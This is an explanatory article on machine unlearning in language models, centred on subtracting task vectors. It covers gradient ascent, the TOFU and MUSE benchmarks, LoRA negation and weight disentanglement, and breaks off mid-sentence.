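# Removing knowledge from language models by subtracting task vectors

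## What it means to make a trained model forget

Machine unlearning means removing particular material that a model has already trained on, without retraining the model from scratch. Someone may want a language model to stop reciting a novel or giving out a private person's phone number, but to keep writing and answering questions as before. One of the many methods researchers have proposed measures how training on the material changes the model, then subtracts that change, which is called a task vector.

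### Where a model keeps what it has learned

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The adjustable numbers in the formula are its weights, and large models have billions of them. The loss measures how badly the model predicts real text. At each position, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

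Gradient descent lowers a model's loss by adjusting its weights. For each weight, the training program uses calculus to find whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with the next batch of text. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller, chosen body of text, starting from the weights of a finished model.

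Training doesn't assign a fact to a particular place in the model. A single passage can nudge almost every weight, and the model uses the same weights for countless other passages. Some methods try to trace where a model stores a fact, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that editing a different layer could change the fact just as well. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two open models facts about invented authors while letting only a random tenth of certain weight groups change, so they knew where the facts had been added. They then ran each of four unlearning methods twice, once on that tenth and once on a different random tenth. The balance between forgetting and retention was about the same, with no statistically significant difference in any comparison.

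In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got a more hopeful result for targeting the weights where knowledge is stored. They planted the personal details of synthetic people in known weights, and a simple method confined to those weights erased the details and withstood attempts to bring them back. The results may disagree partly because of how forgetting is tested, since an answer can vanish from a model's output and still be easy to revive. The approach can't yet be applied to an ordinary model because nobody knows which weights to target, and Boglioni and colleagues found that existing methods mostly miss them.

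Shared weights also explain why making a model forget one subject can harm its performance on others. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, varying how much internal structure biology shared with other subjects. They made each model forget biology to the same degree. Under two of the three unlearning methods, the models with the cleanest separation lost only about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the most entangled model. Under the third, they did only slightly better. The authors acknowledge that the training used to separate biology may have changed the models in other ways, but the data and unlearning methods were the same throughout.

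### Who asks for removal

Privacy law provides the clearest case for making a model forget. In their survey *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain that Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand erasure of their personal data when, for example, they withdraw consent or the processing was unlawful. How this applies to a model's weights is less clear. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, addressed AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. According to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, regulators who find that a developer broke the rules might order it to erase part or all of a dataset, or to retrain the model. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* adds that erasure may be technically complex for such models.

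Copyright holders have a different complaint, that models store copies of their work. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that a Munich court agreed in a case the German music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. The court held that song lyrics were physically fixed in OpenAI's models, since a simple prompt could retrieve them, and that this counted as reproduction. OpenAI had argued that its models learn general patterns and store no specific training data. The ruling was not yet final when The Decoder published *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. If higher courts agree with it, blocking the lyrics at the output would presumably not be enough, because the weights would still contain the copy.

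The third motive is to remove hazardous material. A privacy request concerns a few facts about one person, but a developer who wants a model to be useless for making biological weapons has to remove an ability, which the model may have pieced together from thousands of harmless-looking documents. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou et al., 2024) therefore defines what to forget by the unwanted output, whatever prompt leads to it, and requires that the model also stop producing unwanted outputs that were never in the training data.

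### Retraining as the standard, filtering as the alternative

The usual definition of unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else and on which the model should behave as before. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the altered model behaves like a retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Ren and colleagues write this as a minimisation problem, where the goal is to find, among the models a method can reach, the one whose output probabilities are closest to the retrained model's. A model's utility is its performance on everything except the knowledge meant to be removed.

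A model can fail this standard in two ways. Suppose the forget set describes a novelist with a French name. A model retrained without this set may still guess "Paris" as the birthplace, and sometimes that guess is right. A model under-forgets if it answers correctly more often than the retrained model. It over-forgets if it gives "Paris" a far lower probability than the retrained model does, or if it also loses its knowledge of French geography. Researchers disagree about whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden when a model meets this standard.

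Retraining is seldom an option, because removal requests arrive one at a time and each would mean repeating the whole training run. A developer could instead filter the material out of the training data from the start. Most leading labs do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which also describes a capability as extremely hard to remove once a model has it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested how well filtered models resist an adversary who fine-tunes them on the missing subject. They resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. *DETER* (2026) went beyond filtering by suppressing a subject during the original training, which made the subject even harder to teach back.

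Filtering requires correctly labeling the unwanted documents in an enormous collection, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies as its critical difficulty. Filtering also can't handle a removal request that someone makes after the model is trained. Unlearning has to meet that request.

### Gradient ascent and why it runs away

The most obvious way to undo gradient descent is to run it backwards. Gradient ascent takes the forget set and moves the weights so as to raise the loss on it, making the right answers less and less probable. In symbols, with θ for the weights and p(y|x) for the probability of answer y to prompt x, it minimises

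L(θ) = average of log p(y|x) over the forget set,

which is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because the ordinary loss has no upper limit. Descent stops by itself, since the loss cannot fall below zero and the gradient shrinks as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. Under ascent, the loss is about 6.9 when that probability is one in a thousand and about 13.8 when it is one in a million, and it can rise forever. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, for a simple classifier, the gradient settles at a constant size once the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer. Examples that the model has already forgotten therefore keep moving the weights at full strength, and the model can drift from where it started at a steady rate per step.

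Because other knowledge depends on the same weights, that drift ruins the model. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. Utility falls quickly to zero, the match with the retrained model improves briefly and then worsens, and the output turns to gibberish. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a method that combines ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Asked about an invented author's plans, the model began a plausible sentence and then produced "running running running".

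One common remedy is to mix in ordinary training on the retain set, which helps keep the model useful. Another is to use a loss with a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues do this with negative preference optimization (NPO), which compares the current probability of each unwanted answer with its probability in the original model and makes smaller updates as the answer becomes unlikely. They prove that, in a simplified setting, this slows the divergence exponentially.

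### How researchers measure forgetting

ROUGE-L measures how much a model's text overlaps with a reference text, using the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. If the reference is "the SNP's new treasurer" and the answer is "he is the new party treasurer", that sequence is "the new treasurer". It contains three of the reference's four words, so recall is 0.75, and three of the answer's six, so precision is 0.5. Their harmonic mean (F1) is 0.6.

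The score does not measure whether an answer is true. One invented author in TOFU "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", and a model that replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" still gets six of the phrase's eight words right. A model can also score low on a fact it has fully retained if it rephrases that fact.

Perplexity is computed from the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, rather than from the text it generates. It is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives the three tokens of an answer the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. After successful unlearning, perplexity should rise on the forget set, roughly to the retrained model's level, and stay low elsewhere. Some studies report the inverse of perplexity, which is 1/4 in this example, as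 a length-adjusted probability.

Question answering tests a model's knowledge of facts rather than wording. The researcher asks the model questions about the forget set and the retain set, and scores the answers to each, often with ROUGE-L. For example, after unlearning a batch of news articles, a model should do no better than a retrained model when asked what post Stuart McDonald MP took up, but it should still answer correctly when asked who was affected by a bomb described in a retained article.

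Membership inference is the attempt by an outsider to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Models usually predict text they have trained on better than similar text they have not, so an unusually low loss suggests that a text was included. With a medical model, knowing that a patient's record was in the training data may reveal the patient's disease. The test takes random pairs, each with one passage from the forget set and one that the model never saw, and records how often the forgotten passage has the higher loss. For a model retrained without the forget set, the figure should be near 50 percent. A figure well below that means the model still predicts the forgotten material too well, while a figure well above it means that unlearning has made the material abnormally improbable, which can also reveal that it was in the training data.

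### Two benchmarks: TOFU and MUSE

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) the de facto testbed for language models. To build it, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They specified birthplaces, genres and parents' professions beforehand because, in an early draft, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in the title. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 percent).

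Because the authors are invented, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning. The comparison model therefore takes little compute to make, since the experimenter only has to fine-tune the same starting model on the remaining authors. Besides questions on the forget set and on the authors to be kept, TOFU has 100 questions on real authors and 117 on general world facts, according to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025). These show how far the damage spreads beyond the forgotten material.

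TOFU condenses the results into two scores, model utility and forget quality. Model utility combines nine measurements on the three sets outside the forget set, using a harmonic mean so that one very low score pulls the total down sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 give about 0.08, where a plain average would give 0.80. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true one. If these are 0.1 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and the model still gives the true answer a higher probability. A statistical test compares the ratios across the forget set with those of the retrained model. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, so a high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

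TOFU provides the forget set, whereas in practice someone would first have to find the relevant documents. Its material is also small and artificial. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses two corpora of real text. The first consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, randomly divided into articles to forget, articles to retain and articles the model never sees. In the second, the forget set is the Harry Potter series and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about it, so a method has to remove the novels but keep what the encyclopedia says about the same characters and spells. As in TOFU, the retrained model is a general model fine-tuned only on the retain set, not trained from scratch.

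MUSE has six criteria. The first three reflect what the data owner would want, and the other three reflect what the company running the model would want.

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| No verbatim memorisation | Supply the opening of a forgotten passage and compare the model's continuation with the original (ROUGE-L) |
| No knowledge memorisation | Ask questions about the forget set |
| No privacy leakage | Run membership inference and compare the result with the retrained model's |
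| Utility preservation | Ask questions about the retain set |
| Scalability | Enlarge the news forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens and track utility |
| Sustainability | Make four removal requests in a row, each of 0.8 million tokens, and track utility |

The last criterion is that the method must handle successive removal requests, because the GDPR gives a company 30 days to act on each one. If Bob asks for removal 31 days after Alice, the company cannot wait to handle both requests together. It has to remove Bob's data from the model after it has already removed Alice's.

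## How a task vector is built and subtracted

A task vector is a list of the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, with one entry per weight. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the idea and edited models by adding such vectors to their weights or subtracting them. If θ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights afterwards, the task vector is

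τ = θ_ft − θ.

To weaken what the fine-tuning taught, one multiplies the vector by a positive number λ, the strength, and subtracts the result:

θ_new = θ − λτ.

Researchers call this negation. It needs no further training, and the edited model is as large and as fast as the original.

### An example with two weights

If a model has only two weights, (1.0, 2.0), and fine-tuning changes them to (1.4, 1.9), the task vector is the difference, (0.4, −0.1). Subtracting half of it (λ = 0.5) from the original weights gives (1.0 − 0.2, 2.0 + 0.05), or (0.8, 2.05). Each weight moves from its original value in the opposite direction to the change made by fine-tuning.

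Subtracting a task vector is a form of extrapolation. If the original and fine-tuned weights are two points on a line, subtraction starts at the original point and moves along the line away from the fine-tuned one, to weights that training never reached.

Suppose the model multiplies each weight by one input number and adds the results. The table shows its output for three inputs.

| Input | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Edited model |
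|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), which uses only the first weight | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1), which uses both | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.85 |
| (1, 4), which uses both | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

For the input (1, 0), fine-tuning raised the output by 0.4, and subtraction lowers it by half as much. For (1, 1), the changes to the two weights partly cancel, so fine-tuning and subtraction both have smaller effects. For (1, 4), they cancel exactly. In this model, subtraction always changes the output by −λ times the change from fine-tuning, so it has no effect on inputs whose output fine-tuning didn't change.

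Each layer of a language model feeds its output to the next, so the model's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights. Subtracting a task vector therefore has only approximately the opposite effect of adding it, and the approximation gets worse as the changes grow. Ilharco and colleagues had some reason to expect it to hold well enough. Earlier studies had found that performance on a task usually improves steadily along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one, while accuracy on unrelated tasks hardly changes. If the trend continues in the opposite direction from the original model, subtracting the vector should harm performance on the task and affect little else.

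Theory offers less support for subtracting a task vector than for averaging two models, because subtraction produces weights that lie beyond the models rather than between them. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) tend to lie in one region of low loss, so a weighted average of two of them usually works.

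The shared checkpoint is essential in either case. The units in a layer of a neural network can be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. Even ten units have about 3.6 million possible orders, so two networks trained from different random starting points may compute much the same thing with their weights in different places. In that case, the difference between their weights would be meaningless. Fine-tuning keeps the units in the same order, so the fine-tuned weights still line up with the checkpoint's.

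Some researchers also use "task vector" for something different, a direction in a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. An activation vector has one entry for each number in a layer's output, typically a few thousand, and the operator adds it every time the model runs. In the example above, adding −0.2 to the output would shift all three rows equally, including the one that weight subtraction leaves unchanged. Adding an activation vector also does not change the weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the vector.

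### The first experiments

Ilharco and colleagues first tried subtraction on CLIP, an image classifier from OpenAI that chooses the text label best suited to a picture. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, such as recognising car models, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits, and subtracted each vector from the original model. To check for damage, they measured accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs.

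They then used the method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned it on online comments that annotators had rated as highly toxic, subtracted the resulting vector, and had the edited model continue the phrase "I don't care if this is controversial" a thousand times. They counted the toxic continuations with a separate classifier and used perplexity on Wikipedia articles to measure the damage to ordinary text. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large and for ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model in the study.

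| Model | CLIP: accuracy on the eight tasks | CLIP: accuracy on ImageNet | GPT-2: toxic continuations | GPT-2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| After subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| After applying a random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| After gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

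The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer but pointed in a random direction. In CLIP, it reduced ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did, but it reduced accuracy on the eight tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector. The forgetting therefore depended on the direction of the change to the weights, not just its size.

Gradient ascent removed more of the target but badly damaged the models. GPT-2's perplexity rose above 10 billion, meaning that it gave almost no probability to ordinary words. Guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000. Ilharco and colleagues also tried fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic comments, which left 1.8 percent of continuations toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. Subtraction did better on both measures.

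The losses on ImageNet and in perplexity are small partly because the researchers limited them in advance. They chose the largest λ that kept at least 95 percent of the original ImageNet accuracy, or kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. The experiments therefore measured how much of the target the method could remove within those limits.

The CLIP results also vary widely around their average. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4 to 2.7 percent, well below the 10 percent expected from guessing, so the edit had biased the model against the right answers. This is over-forgetting by the standard of a retrained model. Accuracy on scenes, such as churches and towers, fell only from 68.3 to 50.8 percent. The researchers suspected that ImageNet contained similar pictures, which would have forced them to choose a lower λ, but excluding the overlapping ImageNet categories made little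 difference.

Subtraction worked better in larger models. It reduced the share of toxic continuations from 3.7 to 2.5 percent in GPT-2 Small, from 4.3 to 1.8 percent in GPT-2 Medium, and from 4.8 to 0.8 percent in GPT-2 Large. All three models are tiny by current standards, and even GPT-2 Large still had much room for improvement on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

### Why subtraction may be gentler than gradient ascent

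Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, offer a theoretical reason for the contrast with gradient ascent. A task vector comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which lowers a loss that has a lower bound, while gradient ascent raises the loss with no upper limit. They work out the consequences for logistic regression, a simple classifier with two possible labels.

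The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and gives the first label the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let p be the probability it gives to the correct label of an example. A training step on that example changes the weights by an amount proportional to 1 − p, which shrinks as fine-tuning raises p and grows towards its maximum as gradient ascent lowers p.

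For fine-tuning, the proof uses a standard inequality. If f is the loss, ∇f its gradient, η the step size and L the largest curvature of the loss, one step changes the loss so that

new loss ≤ old loss − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f‖².

When η is less than 2/L, the term in brackets is positive, so every step lowers the loss until the gradient is zero. The loss can't fall below zero, so the sum of these reductions is limited and the gradient must shrink towards zero.

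For gradient ascent, Wuerkaixi and colleagues assume that the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that a step on one example hardly affects the score of another. Each step then lowers p for every example, and each example's contribution to the gradient never shrinks from one step to the next. By induction, the gradient's length never falls below some positive constant √C. The negative of the loss, which gradient ascent minimises, therefore drops by at least ηC per step and goes to minus infinity.

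A model with one weight and one training example illustrates the difference between subtracting a task vector and gradient ascent. Suppose the input is 1, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 1. Fine-tuning for 1,000 steps raises the weight to about 7. Subtracting the task vector with λ = 1 then gives a weight of about −7, at which the correct label has a probability of about one in a thousand. Gradient ascent for 1,000 steps instead lowers the weight to about −1,000, at which the probability is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

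The same case shows a gap in the argument. A bounded loss greatly slows the task vector's growth but doesn't limit its size, because a larger fine-tuned weight always lowers the loss a little further. The theorem also covers only the fine-tuning stage. Subtracting the vector with a large enough λ can still move the model as far from its starting point as gradient ascent would. Finally, the argument applies only to plain gradient ascent, not to negative preference optimization, whose updates also shrink.

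Ilharco and colleagues' experiments suggest a simpler explanation for the contrast, which is that much of the harm from gradient ascent comes from going too far. They chose λ carefully for the task vector, but ran gradient ascent with the settings they had used for fine-tuning and didn't adjust the result. In a further test on image classifiers, they moved only part of the way from the original model to the one that gradient ascent had produced. This greatly reduced the damage to ImageNet accuracy and balanced forgetting and retention better than subtraction did. Subtraction makes it easy to avoid going too far, because one can try many values of λ without training again, but one can scale back gradient ascent in the same way.

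### Behaviours, skills and facts

Writing toxic comments is a behaviour, a tendency that appears in many contexts. The comments used in the GPT-2 experiment were only samples of it, and other toxic comments would presumably have given a similar vector. The researchers didn't need the text from which GPT-2 originally learned the behaviour. Subtraction succeeded to the extent that the model wrote toxic comments less often, even if it still could.

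Recognising digits or traffic signs is a skill, tested on pictures the model has never seen, so here too a sample can represent the whole task. Ilharco and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget how to read text in pictures, which worked well in the larger models, and how to identify about a thousand celebrities, which worked less well. They suggest this was because fine-tuning on the celebrities had barely improved the model's accuracy. Across their image tasks, subtraction lowered accuracy more where fine-tuning had raised it more.

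Removing facts differs from removing a skill or behaviour because the vector has to come from the very facts to be forgotten. Learning where one of TOFU's invented authors was born doesn't help a model predict where another was born. The test is also stricter, because the edited model is compared with one retrained without those facts. The CLIP and GPT-2 experiments had no retrained model and no particular training documents to remove. They support using subtraction against skills and behaviours, but most privacy and copyright requests concern particular facts or texts.

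Those requests also raise a practical difficulty. The model has already trained on the material, perhaps until it could recite it, so it may learn little from fine-tuning on the same material again.

### Which model to fine-tune

In the simplest case, the developer fine-tuned a model only on the forget set, and subtracting the whole vector from the fine-tuned model restores the original. In the two-weight example, (1.4, 1.9) − (0.4, −0.1) = (1.0, 2.0), but anyone who had saved the original weights could have reloaded them instead. Subtraction is more interesting when the model learned the forget set together with material it should keep. Papers use "task vector" for at least three constructions, which differ in where the fine-tuning starts and which model they edit.

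| Source | Model that receives the fine-tuning | Model that the vector is taken away from |
|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | A general pretrained model | The same pretrained model |
| Cai and colleagues | A base model that has not seen the forget set | A model that knows both the forget set and the retain set |
| Lee and colleagues (MUSE) | The model that knows both sets | The same model |

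The construction in the middle row comes from Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tune the untouched base model on the forget set alone, take the difference, and subtract it from the full model, which has learned everything. In symbols, with θ₀ for the base, θ_forget for the base after it has learned the forget set, and θ_full for the full model,

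θ_new = θ_full − λ(θ_forget − θ₀).

In MUSE, Lee and colleagues instead train the full model further on the forget set until it overfits, and then reverse that step:

θ_new = θ_full − λ(θ_more − θ_full),

where θ_more stands for the weights after the extra training and λ is 1. This is Ilharco and colleagues' formula, but the starting model has already learned the exact text. Wuerkaixi and colleagues likewise begin with the current model when they handle a series of requests.

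If the model has memorised the text perfectly, MUSE's vector contains almost nothing about it. At each token, the training signal is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct token, so the signal falls from 0.4 at p = 0.6 to 0.002 at p = 0.998. The rest of the vector comes from the few tokens that the model still gets wrong and from side effects of training. Ilharco and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction works less well when a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly.

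The MUSE results fit this account, at least for books. The full model continued passages from the Harry Potter novels almost word for word, with an overlap score of 99.8 out of 100. After subtraction the score was 99.7, while a retrained model scored 14.3. On news articles, the score fell from 58.4 to 57.2, against 20.8 for a retrained model. The model also answered questions about the articles it was meant to forget slightly better than before. In their introduction, Lee and colleagues call task vectors especially effective at removing memorised material, but subtraction removed very little of it in these tests. Perfect memorisation can't explain the failure on news, where the full model still had plenty to learn. The extra training may have changed the weights too little, since it used a low learning rate (the size of each training step).

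Cai and colleagues' vector has the reverse problem. The base model begins with no knowledge of the forget set, so the vector contains everything needed to learn it, including things that the retain set needs as well. To see when this would be harmless, suppose that the changes from the two sets simply add up:

θ_full = θ₀ + τ_forget + τ_retain.

Subtracting τ_forget with λ = 1 would then leave θ₀ + τ_retain, which is the retrained model. But if both sets are question-and-answer pairs in the same format, learning that format might raise a certain weight by 0.5. Training on both sets together would still raise it by only 0.5. The forget-only vector also contains that 0.5, so subtracting the vector would return the weight to its original value, and the model would lose a format it still needs for the retained answers.

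On MUSE's news articles, this construction removed far too much. Cai and colleagues report that the score for questions about the forget set dropped from 0.644 to 0.011, well below the 0.328 that a retrained model scored. The score for questions about the retain set dropped from 0.555 to 0.023. When they asked the edited model about a retained article on plutonium, it began its answer with "100.0.1." and continued with nonsense.

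The two studies got almost opposite results on the same benchmark, but the difference in construction may not be the only reason. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate ten times that of Lee and colleagues, which would normally give a longer vector, and each group subtracted its whole vector. To separate the effects, someone would have to run both constructions with vectors of equal length, or with λ adjusted to reach the same degree of forgetting.

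Neither construction suits every request. Cai and colleagues' version needs a copy of the model from before it learned the forget set. A developer has one if the model learned the material in a later round of fine-tuning, as in TOFU and MUSE. If the material was in the original training data, no such copy exists, and the developer has to fine-tune the model that already knows it.

The method is fast when a clean base is available. Cai and colleagues timed it on TOFU with a billion-weight model. Fine-tuning the base took 0.4 minutes for 1 percent of the authors and 4.8 minutes for 10 percent, and the subtraction took about a hundredth of a second. Negative preference optimization combined with training on the retain set took 4.7 and 23 minutes, respectively.

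### Subtracting a low-rank adapter

Developers often fine-tune a large model without changing its original weights. The most common technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, for each large weight matrix W, and the layer then uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A together have about 65,000 at a rank (their shared inner dimension) of 8. B starts at zero, so BA does too. After training, BA is the difference between the fine-tuned matrix and the original, so B and A store a task vector in compressed form.

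To subtract the adapter, one changes the sign of either B or A, but not both. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changes the sign of B, which gives −BA. Changing both signs has no effect because the two minus signs cancel: (−B)(−A) = BA. For example, if B is 2 and A is 0.2, the product is 0.4 whether both are positive or both negative. Scaling both matrices also compounds, so halving each one cuts the product to a quarter.

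Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeating the toxicity experiment on GPT-2 Large. The original model produced toxic text 5.8 percent of the time, and a LoRA adapter trained on toxic comments raised this to 34.3 percent. Changing the signs of both A and B left the rate at 34.3 percent. Changing only B's sign lowered it to 0.1 percent and raised perplexity from 16.44 to 16.67. Subtracting a full task vector instead lowered the rate to 2.0 percent and raised perplexity to 16.94. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapters do less unintended damage because they change fewer numbers. The comparison is loose, however, because the adapter was trained with twice as many passes over the data and a much higher learning rate.

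Other kinds of adapter need their own rule. One called (IA)³ multiplies a model's internal values by trained numbers that start at 1. If training raises one of these numbers from 1 to 1.2, the opposite change lowers it to 0.8, so the negated number is 2 minus the trained one. Putting a minus sign before the trained number instead gives −1.2, which flips the sign of the internal value. When Zhang and colleagues tried that, perplexity rose above 800.

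Subtraction is also more complicated when an adapter holds both unwanted material and something useful. Zhang and colleagues worked with Alpaca-LoRA, an adapter that makes Meta's LLaMA model follow instructions. They trained it further on 26,792 instructions paired with toxic replies, then subtracted the resulting change from the original adapter with λ = 0.4. This applies the construction used in MUSE to a behaviour. On 100 instructions that invited toxicity, the share of toxic replies fell from 20 to 6 percent. On 100 ordinary instructions, there were no toxic replies before or after, and GPT-4's rating of helpfulness fell from 7.87 to 7.63 out of 10.

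By their definitions, however, subtracting one adapter from another means combining the B matrices and the A matrices separately, which isn't the same as subtracting the products. With the first adapter's matrices labelled 1 and the second's labelled 2, the result is

(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ − B₂A₁.

Only the first two terms belong in the result. If B₁ = 2, A₁ = 0.3, B₂ = 1 and A₂ = 0.5, the right answer is B₁A₁ − B₂A₂ = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, but the formula gives 0.8. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) avoids the extra terms by multiplying each adapter's B and A together before doing any other arithmetic.

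## Why subtraction can spare other abilities

Subtracting a task vector changes weights that other abilities depend on, yet in the first experiments those abilities suffered little. The usual explanation has two premises. The first is that the model's output changes roughly in proportion to the change in its weights. The second is that moving the weights along the task vector hardly changes the outputs for inputs unrelated to the task.

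In symbols, let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the model's output for an input x. It lists how much that output would change per unit of change in each weight. (Training uses the gradient of the loss instead.) For a small enough step,

f(x; θ − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ) − λ τ·∇f(x),

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Call τ·∇f(x) the overlap between the vector and the input. If the overlap is large for the forget set and near zero for every retained input, subtraction changes the answers about the forget set and leaves the rest alone.

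The two-weight model in the previous section fits this exactly. Its gradient is the input, so the vector (0.4, −0.1) has an overlap of 0.4 with the input (1, 0) and of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 with (1, 4), the input whose output did not change.

Real networks have many layers, and the proportion fails even with two. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. For the input 1, its output is the product of the weights. With weights (1, 2), the output is 2, the gradient is (2, 1), and the gradient's overlap with the same vector is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

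| Strength λ | Output predicted by the formula | Actual output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.46 | 0.36 |

The error grows with the square of λ. Zero overlap doesn't protect the output either when steps are large. For example, the vector (0.5, −1) has no overlap with the gradient (2, 1), but subtracting it gives the weights (0.5, 3) and changes the output from 2 to 1.5.

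### Does the output change in proportion to the weights?

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested this on CLIP in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023). The "tangent space" is the set of models obtained by treating the formula above as exact, so that outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. They fine-tuned CLIP in the ordinary way on the eight tasks Ilharco and colleagues had used, then put each task vector into the formula instead of the real network. If fine-tuning had stayed within the range where the formula holds, the two versions would have been about equally accurate.

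At all three model sizes, the linear version did markedly worse than the real network on the task it was fine-tuned for. When all eight vectors were added to the smallest model, average accuracy was 71.4 percent in the real network and 57.1 percent in the linear version. Fine-tuning therefore takes CLIP outside the range where the linear formula is accurate, and the real network's accuracy depends partly on what the formula leaves out.

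However, the linear version was better for forgetting. The table gives the average accuracy left on the target tasks, where lower is better. As before, the model had to keep 95 percent of its ImageNet accuracy, and each model's ImageNet scores after subtraction differ by at most a point.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary vector, real network | 24.0% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
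| Ordinary vector, linear version | 14.8% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Vector trained in the tangent space | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% |

For the last row, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the linear version directly, so that the vector suited the model they would subtract it from. This tangent-space fine-tuning lowered target accuracy by up to 13.1 points more than ordinary subtraction, but most of the improvement came from switching to the linear version. Training the linear version directly lowered accuracy by about four more points for two of the models and gave no further reduction for ViT-B/16.

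However, the edited model is the linear version, which takes two to three times as long to run every time it is used, because the computer has to work out a derivative alongside every operation. Training it also takes about twice the memory.

### Weight disentanglement

Since CLIP isn't linear, something else has to explain why subtraction works on the real network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the only requirement is weight disentanglement, which means that moving the weights along one task's vector changes the model's outputs only on that task's inputs. Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the amount of each task's vector that someone adds, so that subtracting the first vector means c₁ = −λ. The model is disentangled for these tasks if

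f(x; θ + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ + cₜτₜ) when x belongs to task t, and
f(x; θ + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + …) = f(x; θ) when x belongs to none of them.

Under this definition, the outputs on a task's own inputs can change in any way in response to its vector, not just in proportion to it. The definition also doesn't require subtraction to make the model forget, since a vector of zeros would satisfy it. It does assume that no input belongs to two tasks, which is easy to arrange when one task uses photographs of cars and another uses photographs of handwritten digits.

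To measure how far a classifier falls short, they take two tasks and count how often one task's vector changes the labels the model gives to the other's inputs:

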